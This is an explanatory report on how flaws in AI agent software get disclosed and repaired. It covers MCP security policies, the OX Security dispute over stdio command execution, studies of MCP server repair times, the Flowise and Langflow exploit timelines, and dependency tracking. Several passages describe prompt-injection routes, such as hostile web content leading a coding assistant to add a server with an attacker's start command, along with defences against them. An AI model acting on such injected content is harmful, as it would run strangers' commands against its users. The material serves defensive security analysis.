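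Pacing has the same drawback. Anthropic doesn't send a large number of findings to one project without first trying to agree on a rate the maintainer can sustain, unless attackers are already using the flaws. This is the only part of the policy that resembles an agreement between two parties. Suppose Anthropic had 40 findings in calbridge and Ines agreed to take two a week. Each finding would have its own deadline, so under the 30-day rule she would have about nine open at any time, which is still a lot for someone working in her spare time. The last two would reach her 19 weeks after the first two. Pacing makes the deadline bearable by moving part of the delay to the period before the report, when nobody outside Anthropic can measure it.

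Suggested patches save time without adding delay elsewhere. When Anthropic has the source code and its tools produce a candidate patch, it includes the patch with the report and offers to help finish it. Ines would still have to check that the patch fixes the vulnerability and doesn't break invitations that work today. Project Zero, which also suggests patches, has seen first attempts at a fix that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. For calbridge, where the fix is to reject file names that lead outside a folder, a good candidate patch could probably reduce 30 days of work to a few. It would help much less with a design flaw that affects how several products work together.

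Anthropic also offers maintainers free scanning and, if they qualify, six months of free access to Claude Ultra. The scanning is for established projects with a critical role in infrastructure or security, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as built for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A small calendar connector maintained by one volunteer would probably not be accepted. Ines would get the same 30 days as a large project, plus any guidance and candidate patch included in the report.

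## The dispute over command execution in the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic and OpenAI are also component vendors, because other companies build agents on their models and on the SDKs for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic originally wrote. When somebody reports a flaw in one of these components, the AI company decides whether it counts as a flaw. In a case that became public in April 2026, OX Security reported a weakness that Anthropic decided was not a flaw. OX Security disagreed and reported the same weakness to downstream projects in more than 30 separate disclosures.

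### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise finders

Anthropic and OpenAI both aim to acknowledge a report within three business days, but neither sets a deadline for the repair. Under Anthropic's May 2026 bug bounty policy, finders can also expect a prompt evaluation and "best efforts" to keep them updated. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) offers, where applicable, to confirm the company's repair strategy "within an established timeline", but doesn't specify the timeline. OpenAI shares progress when it has something noteworthy to report.

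The companies ask more of finders than they promise in return. Anthropic asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. OpenAI asks for secrecy while it works on a fix, and discusses a publication date only once it has a fix or a sufficient workaround. Either embargo could last indefinitely. By contrast, a maintainer who gets a reviewed report from Anthropic in January 2027 will normally have 30 or 45 days before Anthropic publishes. Anthropic's promise not to take legal action covers only people who follow its policy, so a finder who publishes without permission may lose that protection.

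Some of the exclusions matter to companies that build on these products. OpenAI won't assign CVE numbers to model behaviour, misconfigurations or "defense-in-depth fixes", which add a second layer of protection behind one that already works. OpenAI could therefore harden a program that Brackwell uses without creating a record that Brackwell's scanners would detect. Anthropic's bounty programme also excludes model behaviour and directs those reports to a separate address. It generally doesn't pay for a widely publicised flaw until a patch has been available for 30 days, which gives its engineers time to install other people's fixes.

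Anthropic decides "at our sole discretion" whether a reported vulnerability exists, and neither of its policies provides an appeal.

### The policies of 264 AI vendors

Many AI vendors promise less than this. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the published disclosure policies of 264 companies from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, compiled in nine AI-related categories. To find out how to report a flaw to each company, they checked the standard contact files that websites publish, the main bug bounty platforms and the company's own site, and ran web searches.

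The study found no channel for reporting vulnerabilities to 96 vendors, or 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 21 vendors gave little more than an email address. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of the companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. Someone who traces a flaw to an agent's model can therefore usually find somewhere to report it, but may not if the flaw is in a supporting tool.

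Few vendors commit to a response time. About 68 vendors, roughly a quarter of the sample, make service commitments, typically expected times for a reply or a repair, and some of them promise only to reply as soon as possible. These commitments appear in 31% of the 120 policies that don't mention AI and in 65% of the 48 that do.

Vendors also disagree about which kinds of flaws they should accept. Ten policies accepted prompt injection and four excluded it, while three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them. Seven of the vendors that excluded some kind of AI flaw said the supposed attack was expected model behaviour. Anthropic gave OX a similar explanation for the behaviour of ordinary program code.

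Piao and colleagues recommend that a company building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's provider or name the provider and direct finders to its policy. Brackwell would then have to disclose that Marlo runs on Orrin Labs' model, which some companies would rather keep private.

The study covers what vendors publish, so it can't show how they treat the reports they get. It also leaves out volunteers like Ines and most small companies, because Gartner doesn't list them. The share of all agent components without a reporting channel is probably higher than 36%. More than 15 vendors revised their rules on AI flaws in the first eight months of 2025, so the shares have probably changed since.

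### How an application starts a local server

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now oversees MCP, the protocol's designers originally had in mind a single application connected to a server process on the same computer. They communicate over standard input and output (stdio), the ordinary text channels between programs. The application starts the server by running a command from its configuration. Marlo's desktop version starts calbridge this way, using a command that Brackwell's engineers wrote. Outsiders can't change that command, so this setup has no vulnerability to report.

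Now suppose Brackwell launches a web version of Marlo with a settings page where customers can connect their own MCP servers by typing the command that starts them. The page accepts the command, Tessel's framework passes it along unchanged, and the SDK runs it on Brackwell's machines with Marlo's permissions. Anyone who can reach the page can therefore run any program there, and perhaps read every customer's calendar. A check in the page, the framework or the SDK might prevent such an attack, so if one occurs, each of the three makers can reasonably blame the other two.

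OX found this problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant that let users enter the start command. Some coding assistants can edit their own MCP configuration, so hostile text on a web page may cause the model to add a server with a start command the attacker chose. Some web products don't show the stdio option to users, but their servers still accept it.

### One refusal and more than 30 disclosures

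The disclosures began in November 2025. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* explains that GPT Researcher used an adapter from LangChain, a maker of agent frameworks, so OX first suspected the adapter. OX then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's SDK and contacted both companies, which both said it was expected.

ITPro also quotes a longer statement to OX, in which Anthropic said there was no valid vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That reasoning fits a coding assistant such as Claude Code, which asks its user before editing a configuration file, but not a web page where a stranger can enter a command without anyone's approval. Anthropic may therefore have been answering a narrower report about its own coding tool. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution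 flaw*, "expected" was the only word Anthropic had put on the record. The rest of its argument reached the public through OX, the other party to the dispute.

According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, after OX's first report, Anthropic revised its security policy to recommend caution with MCP adapters, especially those that use stdio. Under Anthropic's bounty policy, a report that leads the company to describe a security risk in its documentation may earn the finder $100.

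OX then reported the weakness to a series of downstream projects. Several gave the same answer as Anthropic. FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, replied that the specification calls for starting a program. Cursor, a coding editor, pointed out that its users must accept the configuration change. Google's Gemini-CLI team called it a known issue and planned no fix in the near term. The partial list in OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* has 13 products and libraries, including Anthropic's, whose makers rejected the report. Some of them run the commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data, but warns that attackers could still use the machine for free computing.

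Other projects acknowledged a vulnerability, or at least received a CVE number for one. The table compares the statuses in OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April, with those in the company's more detailed advisory as of August 2026.

| Product | CVE number | Status in April | OX's advisory in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Patched | Fixed in stable version 1.83.7 |
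| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched | No fixed version given |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched | Hosted service patched, version 0.15.0 affected |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning to users | Warning from version 0.72.0, all versions affected |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Reported | Affected up to 3.4.4, then the latest version |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Reported | All versions affected |
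| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Reported | Version 4.3.1 affected |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Reported | All versions affected |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Reported, under Bisheng's number | All versions affected |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Reported | All versions affected |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Not in OX's table | Affected up to 4.10.0 |

The advisory names a fixed version for only one product in the table, LiteLLM. OX maintains the advisory and may have missed later fixes to other products. In April, The Hacker News (2026) also listed a vulnerability number for Flowise, a tool for building agents, but no patch. OX's later entry for Flowise lists versions above 3.1.0 as affected, which may be a mistake for versions below 3.1.0.

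The DocsGPT entry probably explains a disagreement in the press coverage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* listed DocsGPT as unpatched, while OX had marked it as patched. DocsGPT had fixed its own website, but people running the open-source version on their own machines were still exposed. The mistake with Jaaz could also have misled users, since anyone who looked up the number OX first gave for it would have found a record for a different product.

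Windsurf is the only coding assistant to receive a CVE number from OX's research. OX found that hostile content could change Windsurf's configuration and run a command without any further action by the user. The other assistants require at least one click, which their makers treat as consent. OX objects that users may approve an edit without knowing what it contains. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its bounty policy for Claude Code. It accepts reports about ways around the permission prompt, but holds users responsible for the consequences if they choose to accept edits automatically.

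### Whether the SDK should change

OX Security's central argument is that one change upstream would have protected everyone. Its technical companion to *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes two proposals it made to Anthropic. Developers could list the permitted commands in advance, so that a user could only choose from the list, or the SDK could refuse to run arbitrary commands unless the developer set an option whose name warns of the danger. OX argues that many developers aren't security specialists and that it is unrealistic to expect tens of thousands of them to discover the same hazard separately.

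There is good evidence that developers keep making this mistake. OX ran commands on six live services with paying customers. The Hacker News lists five earlier, independently reported CVEs that stem from the same issue. One of them is in MCP Inspector, the protocol's own testing tool, so even developers close to the project made the mistake. Users also could not rely on catalogues to keep out hostile servers, because nine of the 11 that OX tested accepted its trial entry.

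According to OX, Anthropic considers the way stdio starts programs a secure default and holds application developers responsible for checking input. Under the MCP project's similar security policy, an application that starts a server has already let it run code, so the SDK doesn't try to protect either program from the other. The policy warns that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". VentureBeat gives the strongest technical objection to a fix: filtering the start command would either break legitimate servers or move the attack to a later step. A software developer commenting on the Tom's Hardware article made the same point about hostile plugins, saying that somebody who supplies both the start command and the program can put the harmful code in the program, where a check on the command won't find it.

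OX's own results partly support this objection. Flowise had limited users to a few approved commands and removed special characters, but OX got around both measures by misusing the arguments of an approved command. OX takes this as proof that individual projects can't solve the problem with filters. But an SDK that approved only the names of programs would give every product that used it the same weakness. A list of complete commands, including arguments, would be much safer, although it would rule out products whose purpose is to let users connect any server.

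The proposed warning option is harder to argue against. It wouldn't stop a determined developer, but it would make Brackwell's engineers notice that their settings page was about to run a stranger's command. However, existing programs would stop working until somebody set the option, and many developers would set it without reading further. OX's claim of instant protection is too strong, because every product would still have to adopt the new SDK.

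OX sells software that finds flaws in code, and its April announcement included new product features that detect this pattern. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to read the headline figures carefully. OX estimates that the weakness affects more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. Download counts are a poor measure of exposure because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. By July, the project's main SDKs were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, far more than the number of programmers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A program that uses the SDK is also safe from this attack if outsiders can't influence the start command. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, found the research well reported but the technical finding narrower than its headline.

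Anthropic probably has the better argument on whether the SDK has a vulnerability. Most programming languages have a function that runs whatever command it receives, and security teams normally blame the application that passes it untrusted input. OX argues more persuasively that the SDK should change anyway, since a modest safeguard could prevent a mistake that many projects have made. A vendor can reject a report and still improve the design, but the disclosure process doesn't push it to do so, because repair deadlines and advisories depend on somebody accepting that there is a vulnerability.

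### Deadlines after a refusal

A refusal sent within three business days would meet Anthropic's acknowledgement target. No repair period then began for the SDK, because there was nothing to repair. Anthropic also had no embargo to negotiate. OX told the company that it intended to publish, and Anthropic did not object.

The refusal also affected companies that had never heard of the dispute. Without an advisory or a CVE number for the SDK, a scanner that checks outside libraries for known flaws, like the one Atlassian runs on marketplace apps, would not flag it. Google's suppliers must install patches for serious flaws within a month of release, but no patch existed. If Tessel had reported the hazard to Anthropic and got the same answer as OX, its customers would have learned of it only if Tessel chose to tell them.

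Each downstream project therefore had its own timetable, and some were slow. OX reported the problem to LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building agents, on 11 January 2026. It tried repeatedly to reach the maintainers but got no direct acknowledgement until 18 March, 66 days later. Anthropic's three-day target would have required an answer by 14 January. When OX published in April, LangFlow had no CVE number for the flaw, and OX's later advisory still lists every version as affected. OX had found more than 915 LangFlow installations open to anyone on the internet.

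The number of projects also made it hard to choose a fair publication date. Attackers can use a detailed account of the flaw in one product to look for it in the others, so a finder can't easily give each maintainer a separate deadline. Waiting for the slowest maintainer would have left LiteLLM's users without an explanation of a flaw that had already been fixed in LiteLLM. OX published the general pattern together with the products it could name, and it still withholds the names of three products in its later advisory.

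An accepted report doesn't guarantee that users will hear about a flaw either. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) covers a warning from Pillar Security that the makers of OpenCode, a coding agent, had fixed a critical remote code execution (RCE) flaw without announcing it. Such flaws let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. Users who hadn't updated had no reason to hurry. For them, the result was much the same as if the report had been refused, although a fixed version existed.

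A contract could deal with part of this problem by basing the duty to report on what a behaviour allows, rather than on whether the vendor calls it a "vulnerability". If Brackwell pays for Tessel's framework, it could require Tessel to pass on any report that Tessel closes as expected behaviour, provided the behaviour lets somebody run commands or read data. Brackwell would then find out that its settings page needed a check, and could add one in an afternoon, even if Tessel still believed that its own code was correct. The clause would have to be narrow, because a busy project closes many worthless reports and Brackwell wouldn't want to read them all.

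### Who receives MCP reports now

A finder with the same complaint would now send it to the maintainers of the SDK concerned. Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The Java SDK's instructions used to say that Anthropic maintained the SDK and direct reports to the company's form on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. *Update SECURITY.md to use GitHub Security Advisories*, a change by a contributor with the username localden, replaced that text with directions to use GitHub's private reporting.

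Reports sent to the new address may still be read by the same people. Tom's Hardware wrote in April that Anthropic was still responsible for maintaining the reference SDKs, even though the foundation governed the protocol. The Model Context Protocol project's policy doesn't promise an acknowledgement within three business days or any other period, so finders may have lost that assurance in the move. If the cause of a problem lies in the specification, the SDK's maintainers "will discuss this with the specification maintainers". The policy doesn't say how long that may take or who decides if they disagree.

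The project does accept reports about its SDKs. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* describes a 2026 flaw in which the Python SDK followed redirects to unrelated websites and sent them the user's credentials. In OX's case, by contrast, the SDK ran the command the application gave it. The policy counts injection flaws in the official SDKs as vulnerabilities, so OX could argue that its report describes one. But the policy also lists intentional behaviours that don't qualify, and given how it describes stdio, the maintainers would probably reject the report again.

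The protocol's largest revision so far, released on 28 July 2026, included no announced change to how applications start local servers. But it tightened the rules for logging in to remote servers and fixed a flaw that could lead an application to confuse one login service with another. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision as a whole shifts security enforcement from the protocol to the developers who use it. If so, the project has moved further toward Anthropic's position since the dispute.

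The project's Security Interest Group still lists the isolation of stdio processes among its topics, along with how applications can verify the programs they start. Any change to the protocol itself would be slow. Under a deprecation policy adopted with the July release, features being phased out must keep working for at least 12 months, so a decision in December 2026 to retire free-form start commands might not take effect until December 2027. OX's warning option could come sooner, because it would change only the SDKs and not the messages that applications and servers exchange.

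## Response and repair times in open-source agent software

Ines never promised anyone a repair date, so Brackwell can only estimate how long it will wait for a fix from how quickly other maintainers have acted. Anthropic's count of patched flaws is of little use for this estimate because it mixes old and new reports. Three studies from 2026 examine MCP software more closely. The histories of Flowise and Langflow, two open-source tools for building agents, show what can happen to users once a flaw is public.

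### 53 flaws in MCP servers

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, examined 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers. In February 2026 they searched the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of CVE records, for "MCP". Of the 116 results, 35 concerned open-source servers. They also searched the security advisories and issues of 100 popular MCP server projects on GitHub. The advisories overlapped with the database, but the issues contained 18 more vulnerabilities.

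About half of the 53 flaws let an attacker run commands on the server's machine. Another nine let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, as the calbridge flaw does. Maintainers took an average of 37.3 days to repair a flaw. The unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended.

| Maintainers' reaction | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired the flaw as a high priority | 33 | 62.3% |
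| Replied, but did not mitigate the flaw | 9 | 17.0% |
| Repaired the flaw as a low priority | 8 | 15.1% |
| Did not respond | 3 | 5.7% |

Maintainers rarely failed to reply. In nine cases they replied but left the flaw in place, which was three times as common as not replying. Anthropic and OpenAI offer finders only a deadline for acknowledging reports, which would not help in those nine cases.

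The average of 37.3 days understates repair times because it leaves out the slowest cases. The reactions imply that maintainers repaired 41 flaws and left 12 open. Counting those 12 at their age when the study ended raises the average for all 53 to about 50 days, and it would keep rising until somebody repaired them. Small projects may take longer still, but the data underrepresents them because the GitHub search covered only popular projects and a flaw in an obscure server is less likely to get a CVE record.

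The repairs were fairly large, changing an average of 204 lines of code in three or four files, although a few big rewrites could account for much of that. Four of the 41 repairs didn't work. Shi and colleagues describe a related problem with Markdownify, a server that converts web pages into plain text. An attacker could make it fetch pages from the private network it ran on. A contributor added a check on the addresses, but a user pointed out that the check could be bypassed in the same ways as the project it was based on.

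### When the 37 days begin

Shi and colleagues measure repair time from the earliest public report of a flaw to the source code change that fixes it. By that method, Ines would have a repair time of zero, because the finder told her about the attachment flaw privately on 11 March and the public first heard of it on 20 April, when she released the fix. If the finder had described the flaw in a public issue on 11 March, the same fix released on the same day would count as taking 40 days.

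The study doesn't separate these two situations. If many of the 41 repairs followed private reports, the flaws first reported publicly must have taken longer than 37.3 days to repair on average. That figure is therefore probably too low to guide deadlines that run from a private report, such as the 30 days that Anthropic will allow from January 2027 for serious flaws. It already exceeds that limit by a week. It is a better measure of danger, since it counts only the days when attackers could read about an unrepaired flaw.

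The measured repair time also ends before most users are protected, because it ends when the source code is changed. Only people who build the program themselves can use the fix at that point. Everyone else has to wait for a release, and Brackwell's customers have to wait longer, until Brackwell adopts that release.

Brackwell could protect some users in the meantime. Shi and colleagues' tool, SpellSmith, rewrites the descriptions a model reads before it uses an MCP server, adding the likely risks and the kinds of requests to refuse. It also makes the model review each planned call. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, 63.9% of 792 malicious prompts succeeded at least once without this protection, and only one did with it. The method doesn't need the maintainer's help, so it could serve as a compensating control of the kind OpenAI accepts from suppliers that miss a repair deadline.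 But it can only stop attacks that depend on a decision by the model. In calbridge, the dangerous file name comes from the invitation, and the server uses it without any input from the model.

### Servers without a security contact

Maintainers can't start a repair until they receive a report. In July 2026, Padilla found 640 MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach, ran automated tests on 414 of them and checked the serious results by hand (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). The research produced 68 advisories in about ten weeks, more than one per working day.

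Most of the servers' authors were individual developers. Many had no security contact, no published instructions for reporting a flaw and no process for dealing with one. Padilla usually sent the advisory through GitHub's private reporting feature. If a project didn't offer it, he opened an issue in its repository. Anyone can read issues in a public repository, so a finder who opens one must either leave out the details and hope for a reply, or give up the embargo.

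Padilla postponed publishing response rates because many of the 90-day embargoes were still running in August. He reports that some developers acknowledged and patched a flaw within 24 hours, others were silent for weeks, and some had abandoned their code while the server was still online. The advisories allow a rough estimate of the response rate, since 19 were public and 49 were under embargo. Ten weeks is shorter than a 90-day embargo, so most of the 19 probably came out early because a maintainer had responded. If so, maintainers responded to at least a quarter of the advisories, and perhaps to many more, since a maintainer can respond and still want the embargo to continue. The other 49 embargoes should have expired by the end of November.

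Hosted servers also make it difficult to tell whether anyone has repaired a flaw. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later, including nine of the 41 he had rated critical. Some of their operators may have acted on a warning, but a server that disappears can return at another address with the same flaw. An operator could therefore appear to meet a repair deadline by switching the server off temporarily.

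A vulnerability may also need to be reported to both the code's maintainer and the server's operator. Padilla tested running servers, but GitHub advisories go to whoever maintains the code. If someone else runs a copy, as Dayhold does with calbridge, the maintainer can fix the code promptly while that server remains vulnerable.

### Tests in place of reports

One finder can also have far more reports than a project can read. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) compared the ten official MCP SDKs with the 275 rules in the protocol's specification. Their software flagged 1,265 places where a missing rule might help an attacker. Each report took them about 30 minutes to write, so reporting everything would have taken more than 500 hours. Maintainers took about two days on average to assess and answer each report.

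The researchers sent 26 reports. Maintainers acknowledged 20 and gave five of those high priority. The maintainers were also planning a set of conformance tests, which check automatically whether an SDK follows the specification, and invited the researchers to contribute tests that would demonstrate each failure. Maintainers could run these tests whenever the code changed. If a test that used to fail now passes, others can also confirm that the gap has closed without relying on the maintainer's word.

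This approach suits the findings better than individual disclosure, because many of them are closer to missing features than to vulnerabilities. The researchers' software identified 1,270 missing rules, and its security filter classified all but five as exploitable. They estimate that about 14% of the missing rules it reports are false positives. One accepted report was about a missing setting for how often programs check that a connection is alive. Another was about the Python SDK's failure to notify an application when a server changes its tools, which a malicious server could exploit to add new instructions unnoticed. But a malicious server could presumably withhold the notification even if the SDK supported it.

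A public test would be a poor way to report the calbridge flaw, because a test that tries to save a file outside the intended folder would show attackers what to do. Yang and colleagues faced this problem with their public reports, so they left out how an attacker could use each gap. Tests also don't set a date for the repair. The Python SDK's maintainers received 20 reports and closed five as duplicates of the planned test project, so those five findings had to wait for the whole project.

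### Flowise and Langflow

Flowise's CustomMCP feature accepts settings for connecting to an outside MCP server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025), an advisory dated 15 September, the feature ran those settings as code without any security check. An attacker who could submit settings could therefore take over the machine. The official CVE record, MITRE's *Flowise has Remote Code Execution vulnerability* (2025), followed on 22 September with the maximum severity score of 10. The fixed version, 3.0.6, came out the same month.

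Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* quotes VulnCheck's announcement that its sensors had detected attacks on the flaw for the first time. longform.social dates the detection to 6 April 2026, 203 days after the advisory. Attacks may have begun earlier without reaching VulnCheck's sensors. SonicWall's *FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution (CVE-2025-59528)* also reports active exploitation but gives no date. VulnCheck counted between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise installations exposed to the internet, though SecurityWeek cautions that nobody knows how many still ran a vulnerable version.

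Langflow's maintainers published an advisory for CVE-2026-33017 at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. The flaw let anyone run code on a Langflow server with a single request, without logging in. The security company Sysdig set up decoy Langflow servers within hours and recorded the first attack at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that no exploit code was public at that point. The attackers had worked from the advisory, which gave the vulnerable web address and explained how to insert code. Less than 25 hours after publication, one attacker was copying the settings in which Langflow servers typically keep passwords and access keys.

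At that stage Langflow's users had no fixed release to install, although many soon believed they did. The NVD and GitHub's advisory database both listed version 1.8.2 as safe, and Langflow's release notes for that version mentioned a fix. On 26 March, Engelberg and Ouzan of the security company JFrog ran a public exploit against 1.8.2, and it worked (*Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, 2026). The maintainers' advisory correctly named 1.9.0 as the first safe version, but they hadn't released it yet. Engelberg and Ouzan advised people to switch to a nightly test build, in which the exploit failed. Langflow (2026) announced version 1.9 on 13 April.

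| | Flowise | Langflow |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 15 September 2025 | 17 March 2026 |
| Working fix in an official release | September 2025 | Announced 13 April 2026 |
| First attack detected | 6 April 2026, by VulnCheck | 18 March 2026, by Sysdig |
| Time from advisory to first detected attack | 203 days | 20 hours |
| Position of users on the day of that attack | A fix had been available for more than six months | The fix was still 26 days away |

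The two flaws were similarly severe, so a severity score wouldn't have predicted the difference. Ease of attack may explain some of it. Sysdig says Langflow's vulnerable address was public by design, so attackers could easily scan the internet for targets. Security Affairs reports that attacking Flowise required an API token, a kind of access key, but SonicWall describes an attack that needs no login. If most installations did require a token, mass scanning would have been less useful to attackers.

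### What a "patch released" target misses

Flowise would meet most targets for releasing a patch, at least if the time were counted from the advisory. VulnCheck still thought the flaw warranted a public warning half a year later, because a patch doesn't protect installations that nobody updates. The maintainers could do little about this, since they couldn't install version 3.0.6 on other people's machines.

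Langflow announced a working fix 27 days after the advisory. Atlassian allows 12 weeks to repair critical flaws in apps that customers run on their own servers, so Langflow would have met that target with more than eight weeks to spare. But its users were under attack for almost all of those 27 days. A repair time that is reasonable while a flaw is secret can be far too long once the details are public, and a target that counts only the days until release does not account for this difference.

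Langflow's version 1.8.2 shows another weakness in such a target. If Brackwell's contract with Tessel counted a flaw as repaired once Tessel named a fixed version, a mistake like Langflow's would end the measured repair time while the attack still worked. The contract could instead require someone to run the original exploit against the new release. The finder of the calbridge flaw did this for Ines before she published anything, and it probably took less than a day. Tessel would have to test the packages that customers download. Engelberg and Ouzan tested Langflow's Python package and its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, and found both vulnerable.

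The order of the fix and the advisory also matters. Ines released hers together, while Langflow's maintainers published the advisory almost four weeks before the fix. Publishing the advisory first can be right if attackers already know about the flaw, because users can then disconnect their servers. But Sysdig's timeline contains no attacks before the advisory, and the advisory gave attackers what they needed to exploit the flaw.

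Even the right order would have left Marlo's users exposed. If attackers had moved as fast on calbridge as they did on Langflow, the first attacks would have come on 21 April. Brackwell shipped its update 13 days later, on 4 May, and the last user installed it on 25 May. Sysdig puts the median time organisations take to install a patch at about 20 days. Sysdig sells software that detects attacks in progress, so it has an interest in emphasising slow patching, but in the calbridge example users would be exposed even if they patched at a normal speed. Brackwell has more control than Ines over the 13 days before the update shipped. It could prepare a faster release process for security fixes, or a way to switch off calbridge remotely, without any agreement with her.

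### How the news reaches companies downstream

Brackwell can move quickly only if it hears about the fix, which for open-source components usually depends on databases. A maintainer publishes an advisory on GitHub, which adds it to its database, and other services copy the entry. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), for example, is a machine-readable version of the Langflow advisory, imported from GitHub. Scanning programs compare such entries with the packages a project depends on, and alert its developers when a name and version match.

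The system is fast and does not require a customer list, but it also copies mistakes. While the databases listed Langflow 1.8.2 as safe, a scanner that relied on them would have reported that version as safe too. Langflow's maintainers corrected the entry soon after JFrog alerted them, but a company that had already scanned would have had to scan again to find out. Timing can also differ between sources. The CVE record for Flowise appeared a week after the date on GitLab's advisory, so a company that watched only CVE records might have learned of the vulnerability a week late.

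Some vendors also publish their own notices. IBM, which owns Langflow, has issued a security bulletin that lists CVE numbers, severity scores and the affected Langflow versions. For a company to act on the bulletin, someone there still has to read it and know that the company uses Langflow.

A software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product and their versions, helps with that last step. If Brackwell had given its customers one, they could have looked up calbridge on 20 April and disconnected their calendars instead of waiting two weeks for Brackwell's update. They couldn't have learned from the list whether an attacker could reach the flaw in Marlo. It wouldn't have helped Ines find Brackwell either, because a product's maker gives the SBOM to its customers, not to the makers of its components.

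Ordinary SBOM tools also miss much of what an agent depends on. They read the files in which programmers declare software packages, but an agent skill may mention the package, other skill or MCP server it needs only in its written instructions (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Skills Are Not Islands*). Of the 1.43 million skills in that study, about 22% relied on an outside service, 15% on software packages and 9% on other skills.

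Many of these dependencies are indirect. If a skill uses a second skill that needs a package, the first skill needs the package too, although its author may not know about it. Jia and colleagues found that skills inherited more than 70% of their packages from other skills in both main package collections they examined. The share was 93% for MCP services with possible vulnerabilities, so somebody who reviewed only the skill they were installing would miss nearly all of those services.

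As a remedy, the researchers propose a SkillBOM, a list that covers skills and services as well as packages. Their tool builds it by reading the instructions and code and following the chain of dependencies, and it leaves uncertain matches out of the main list. They also recommend that skill developers record the exact version and origin of everything they reuse, and that skill installers warn about known flaws in indirect dependencies.

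Duplicate names and missing records of origin are a serious obstacle to alerting users and distributing repairs. Nearly 59% of the skills shared a name with at least one other skill, so an alert that gave only a name could reach the wrong people. Claude Code users have also complained that skills circulate as plain copies without the original's address or version. If Ines published a calendar skill and later repaired it, existing copies would remain unrepaired, and their owners would have no record that the skill came from her.

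The dependencies of hosted services are even harder to list. The SkillBOM tool records that a skill uses a service but doesn't look for what the service depends on. Its list for a skill that uses Dayhold's connector would include Dayhold but not calbridge, which Dayhold runs. A contract can do more than a scanner here, because Dayhold knows what it runs and could agree to tell its customers when a flaw affects its service.

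### Fixes without a CVE record

All of these alerts depend on somebody publishing the flaw. Security researchers complain that some vendors repair flaws, or pay the people who find them, without issuing a CVE record. The unannounced fix in OpenCode is a documented example. Vendors can pay for reports and still disclose the flaws, as The Plugin People did when they promptly told customers about a flaw reported through their bounty programme.

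The study by Shi and colleagues suggests that flaws in MCP software often lack CVE records. They found 18 of their 53 flaws, about a third, only in GitHub issues. These flaws were public, but a company whose scanner relied on CVE records would probably have received no alert about them. Some of the 18 may have CVE records that don't contain the term "MCP", and some were perhaps still unrepaired, so the figure doesn't show how many maintainers fixed a flaw without announcing it.

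A missing record isn't always a sign of concealment. A volunteer may not know how to request a CVE number, or may see the problem as an ordinary bug. The reports that Yang and colleagues posted publicly described gaps in compliance with the specification, so a maintainer who closed one might reasonably log it as routine work. A project can also publish a record without drawing attention to the fix. Langflow's announcement of version 1.9 describes a new assistant, version control and a display of token usage, but doesn't mention that the release fixed a flaw under active attack. A user who read only that post might have delayed upgrading.

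The best argument for staying silent about a vulnerability is that publishing details helps attackers within a day, as Langflow's advisory seems to show. This argument is reasonable for a hosted service, whose users have nothing to install. It is much weaker for open-source software, because attackers can study the corrected code, while most users will never look at it. A maintainer can reduce the risk by publishing the affected versions and severity with the fix and withholding the technical explanation for some weeks, much as Google Project Zero does.

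Brackwell could require Tessel to report every security fix in its framework, whether or not the flaw has a CVE number, but it can't require the same of Ines. If she fixed a flaw without publishing an advisory, Brackwell would have to read the changes to her code to learn of it, or install each new version of calbridge to be sure of getting the fix.

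## The EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties

Ines has not promised to tell Brackwell anything about calbridge. Since 11 September 2026, however, Brackwell has been legally required to warn public authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers have used a flaw in Marlo, including one in calbridge. This duty comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which binds manufacturers that supply software or devices in the EU, wherever they are based.

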